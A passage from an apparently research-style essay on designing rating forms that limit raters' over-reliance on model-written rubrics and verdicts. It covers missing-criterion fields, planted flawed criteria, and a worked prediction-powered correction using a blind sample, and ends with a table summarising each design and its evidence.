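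A field for missing criteria addresses omissions more directly, but people may underuse it, just as participants in the car experiment underused "all other problems". Wording the prompt as "This list is incomplete. What else matters here?" could help, because it resembles the warning that led people to name more objectives in the research by Bond and colleagues, whereas "Any other comments?" makes the list sound nearly finished.

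The results of Beck and colleagues suggest that objecting should also take little effort. A rater should be able to tick "something is missing" and describe the problem only if they can. An empty field is still weak evidence that the list of criteria is complete.

Raters also need permission to reject a criterion, which those in RubricBench didn't have. A form could let raters mark a criterion as wrong or irrelevant, with instructions that make clear this is part of the job. But raters who drop different criteria no longer score the same thing. To keep scores comparable, the developer could calculate each score with all the criteria, record the rejections separately, and review any criterion that several raters reject independently. This would not reveal criteria that are missing from the rubric.

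When raters check a model's verdicts, the form can require them to choose a label themselves instead of approving the model's. Project KALEIDOSCOPE, an evaluation tool from GovTech in Singapore, uses this design to reduce automation bias. In its pilot, eight users reviewed about 40 outputs. Five of the six who answered a questionnaire said the tool made evaluation more efficient, but Tan and colleagues didn't test whether choosing a label made users' judgments more independent.

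Other evidence suggests that requiring raters to act on each label has a small effect. Berzak and colleagues' reviewers had to act on every label and still favored the program's answers, and raters in the experiment on pandemic conversations often followed GPT-4's suggestions even when they had to tick the labels themselves.

KALEIDOSCOPE counts an LLM judge toward the automated score only if its F1 against the reviewers' labels is above 0.5. In the pandemic experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was just below that level against unassisted raters and well above it against raters who had seen its labels. The two projects calculate F1 slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that a judge could pass this test only because the reviewers had seen its labels. Having reviewers label the test data without seeing the judge's labels would avoid the problem.

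### Who should supply the criteria?

A developer can combine lists of criteria from several models instead of changing how raters use one model's list. This helps if the models leave out different things. Suppose each of three models has a 40% chance of leaving rest breaks off its list. If their omissions are independent, the combined list will lack rest breaks only 6.4% of the time. If the omissions come from a shared tendency, the figure could stay close to 40%.

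Different models seem to miss some of the same criteria. All five models in the nutrition study by Szymanski and colleagues at first left out follow-up questions to the user, so combining their lists wouldn't have filled that gap. A combined list can also give too much weight to a concern that several models repeat in different words, and its length may make raters think it is complete.

Designers could also show raters two opposed lists of criteria, such as one that puts a tour's sights first and one that puts comfort first. The closest test is in the study by Jain and colleagues, where one group saw arguments for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

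The raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of assistance. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides. Two short lists of criteria might work better by making a trade-off visible, but both lists could still omit the same criterion.

A third option is for people to decide what matters and for models to do the repetitive work. Dietz recommends this in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* because both usual approaches have problems. People who correct a model's verdicts may be anchored by them. Blind rating avoids this, but raters must then reduce a long response and a complex rubric to one score without help. The task is tedious, and they interpret the rubric differently, overlook information and lose interest.

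In Dietz's alternative, experts list the pieces of information that a good answer to each request needs, and a language model looks for them in many answers. For the Lisbon tour, someone who knows elderly travelers would write "regular rest breaks", and the model would check thousands of plans for them.

RubricBench offers some support for this division of labor, since LLM judges did much better with human-written rubrics than with their own. But leaving the matching to a model may reduce accuracy somewhat, because Gemini applied those rubrics less accurately than the human raters did.

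The objection to unaided raters is strongest when each response gets only one rating, because random errors tend to cancel out when several people rate the same item. In the round where Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people with search results and evidence, individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 75.1%, while a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. A shared pull toward a model's answer doesn't cancel out. Neither do errors that people share without a model's help, as Dietz points out, so a majority vote will still miss rest breaks if most raters forget about them.

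Dietz also overstates the case against having people correct a model's verdicts when it cites Agudo and colleagues as evidence of "blind agreement". Only 25 of the 150 people in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment accepted the AI's wrong rating, although many others became less accurate.

Even when people write the criteria, a model may influence them. Dietz's group is developing tools that help experts write their lists and mark the items already identified in each response, so that experts don't have to keep rereading similar text. But the marks could also draw attention to what is already on the list and away from what isn't.

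### Planting flawed criteria

Some raters may accept whatever the model gives them, however the form is designed. Developers can measure how often this happens by planting errors in the model's output. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a related technique from forensic science, the evidence line-up, in which examiners must match a trace to the right sample in a set that also contains foils (deliberately wrong choices).

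To test whether raters catch bad criteria, a developer can add one to the rubric, such as "the tour includes at least ten sights", and count how many raters object. To test whether they notice omissions, the developer has to delete a criterion that experts consider essential, such as one on rest breaks. A rater who always objects to the added criterion might never notice that the one on rest breaks is missing.

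A few planted errors per rater give only a rough estimate of the rater's catch rate. If a rater catches 12 out of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Pooling results from several raters gives a more precise average but hides differences between them.

The result also depends on how obvious the plants are. Experts in EduPanel flagged the largest planted errors almost twice as often as the smallest. Raters who expect plants may also check more carefully than usual. A planted criterion can distort the scores of real responses, so the developer should leave those scores out of the final data.

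### Correcting the average with a blind sample

Blind rating of every response may cost too much, but a developer can use a random blind sample to estimate how far off assisted ratings are on average, and then correct for it. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses this correction to combine many cheap labels with a few trusted ones.

Suppose raters use a model-written rubric to judge 10,000 Lisbon tours and accept 70% of them. The developer randomly selects another 500 tours from the same source and has two separate groups rate them, one using the rubric and one that hasn't seen it.

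| | Blind rater accepts | Blind rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted rater accepts | 300 | 55 |
| Assisted rater rejects | 10 | 135 |

The assisted raters accept 355 of the 500 tours, or 71%, and the blind raters accept 310, or 62%. The assisted ratings are therefore 9 points too high, if the blind ratings are the standard. The developer applies that difference to the large set:

corrected estimate = assisted rate on the large set + (blind rate − assisted rate on the sample)

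This gives 70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%.

The blind sample alone already gives an estimate of 62%, so the reason for using the assisted ratings as well is precision. With 500 blind ratings, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points. For the corrected estimate, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of assisted ratings / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 500)

An accepted tour counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0. The variance of the assisted ratings is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two ratings differ on 65 of the 500 tours, or 13%, so the variance of the differences is 0.13 − 0.09² = 0.122. The margin of error is about 3.2 points. Reaching the same precision with blind ratings alone would take about 890 of them.

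The correction works well only if assisted and blind raters usually agree about individual tours. If they disagreed on 195 of the 500 tours, with the same 9-point difference overall, the margin would be about 5.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the assisted ratings.

Correcting the average can support a claim about what share of a model's plans people find acceptable, but it doesn't show which of the 10,000 ratings are wrong, so it can't repair the labels used to train a reward model. The error may also be larger for some groups of responses than for others. If the rubric's main fault concerns elderly visitors, a sample of all travel plans could make that fault look minor.

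The blind raters may instead have been wrong. If they overlooked a dangerous staircase that the rubric reminded assisted raters to check, the correction would reintroduce their mistake. Someone therefore needs to read the 65 tours on which the ratings differ, preferably without knowing which rating was blind. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that people judge first, the AI offer a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee examine the disagreements.

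### What each design addresses

| Design | What it mainly addresses | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | Anchoring on a verdict | Verdicts on facts, by Jain and colleagues |
| Routing uncertain cases to people | The model's own errors, not steering | Verdicts on facts, by Jain and colleagues |
| Blind verdict first | All routes, but only for the first verdict | Answers and verdicts, by Buçinca and colleagues and Agudo and colleagues; scores in EduPanel |
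| Own criteria first | Omission | No test with raters; a small study of topic lists is the closest |
| Limits on later changes | Anchoring and omission | No test of the limits; a test of order alone found no benefit |
| Overall verdict beside the criteria | Omission, weighting and compliance | Rubric scores and whole judgments separately, in *JudgmentBench* |
| Field for missing criteria | Omission | No test with raters |
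| Permission to reject a criterion | Compliance | No test with raters |
| Choosing a label instead of approving one | Automation bias toward a verdict | A pilot with labels by Tan and colleagues, without a comparison group |
| Lists from several models | Omission | No test with raters |
| Opposed lists | Omission and weighting | Opposed verdicts on facts, by Jain and colleagues |
| People name criteria, models match them | Omission and weighting | Criteria, with LLM judges applying human rubrics in RubricBench |
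| Planted flaws | Measures whether raters notice errors | Wrong scores in EduPanel, not flawed criteria |
| Random blind sample | Measures the combined effect of all routes | No test with model-written criteria |
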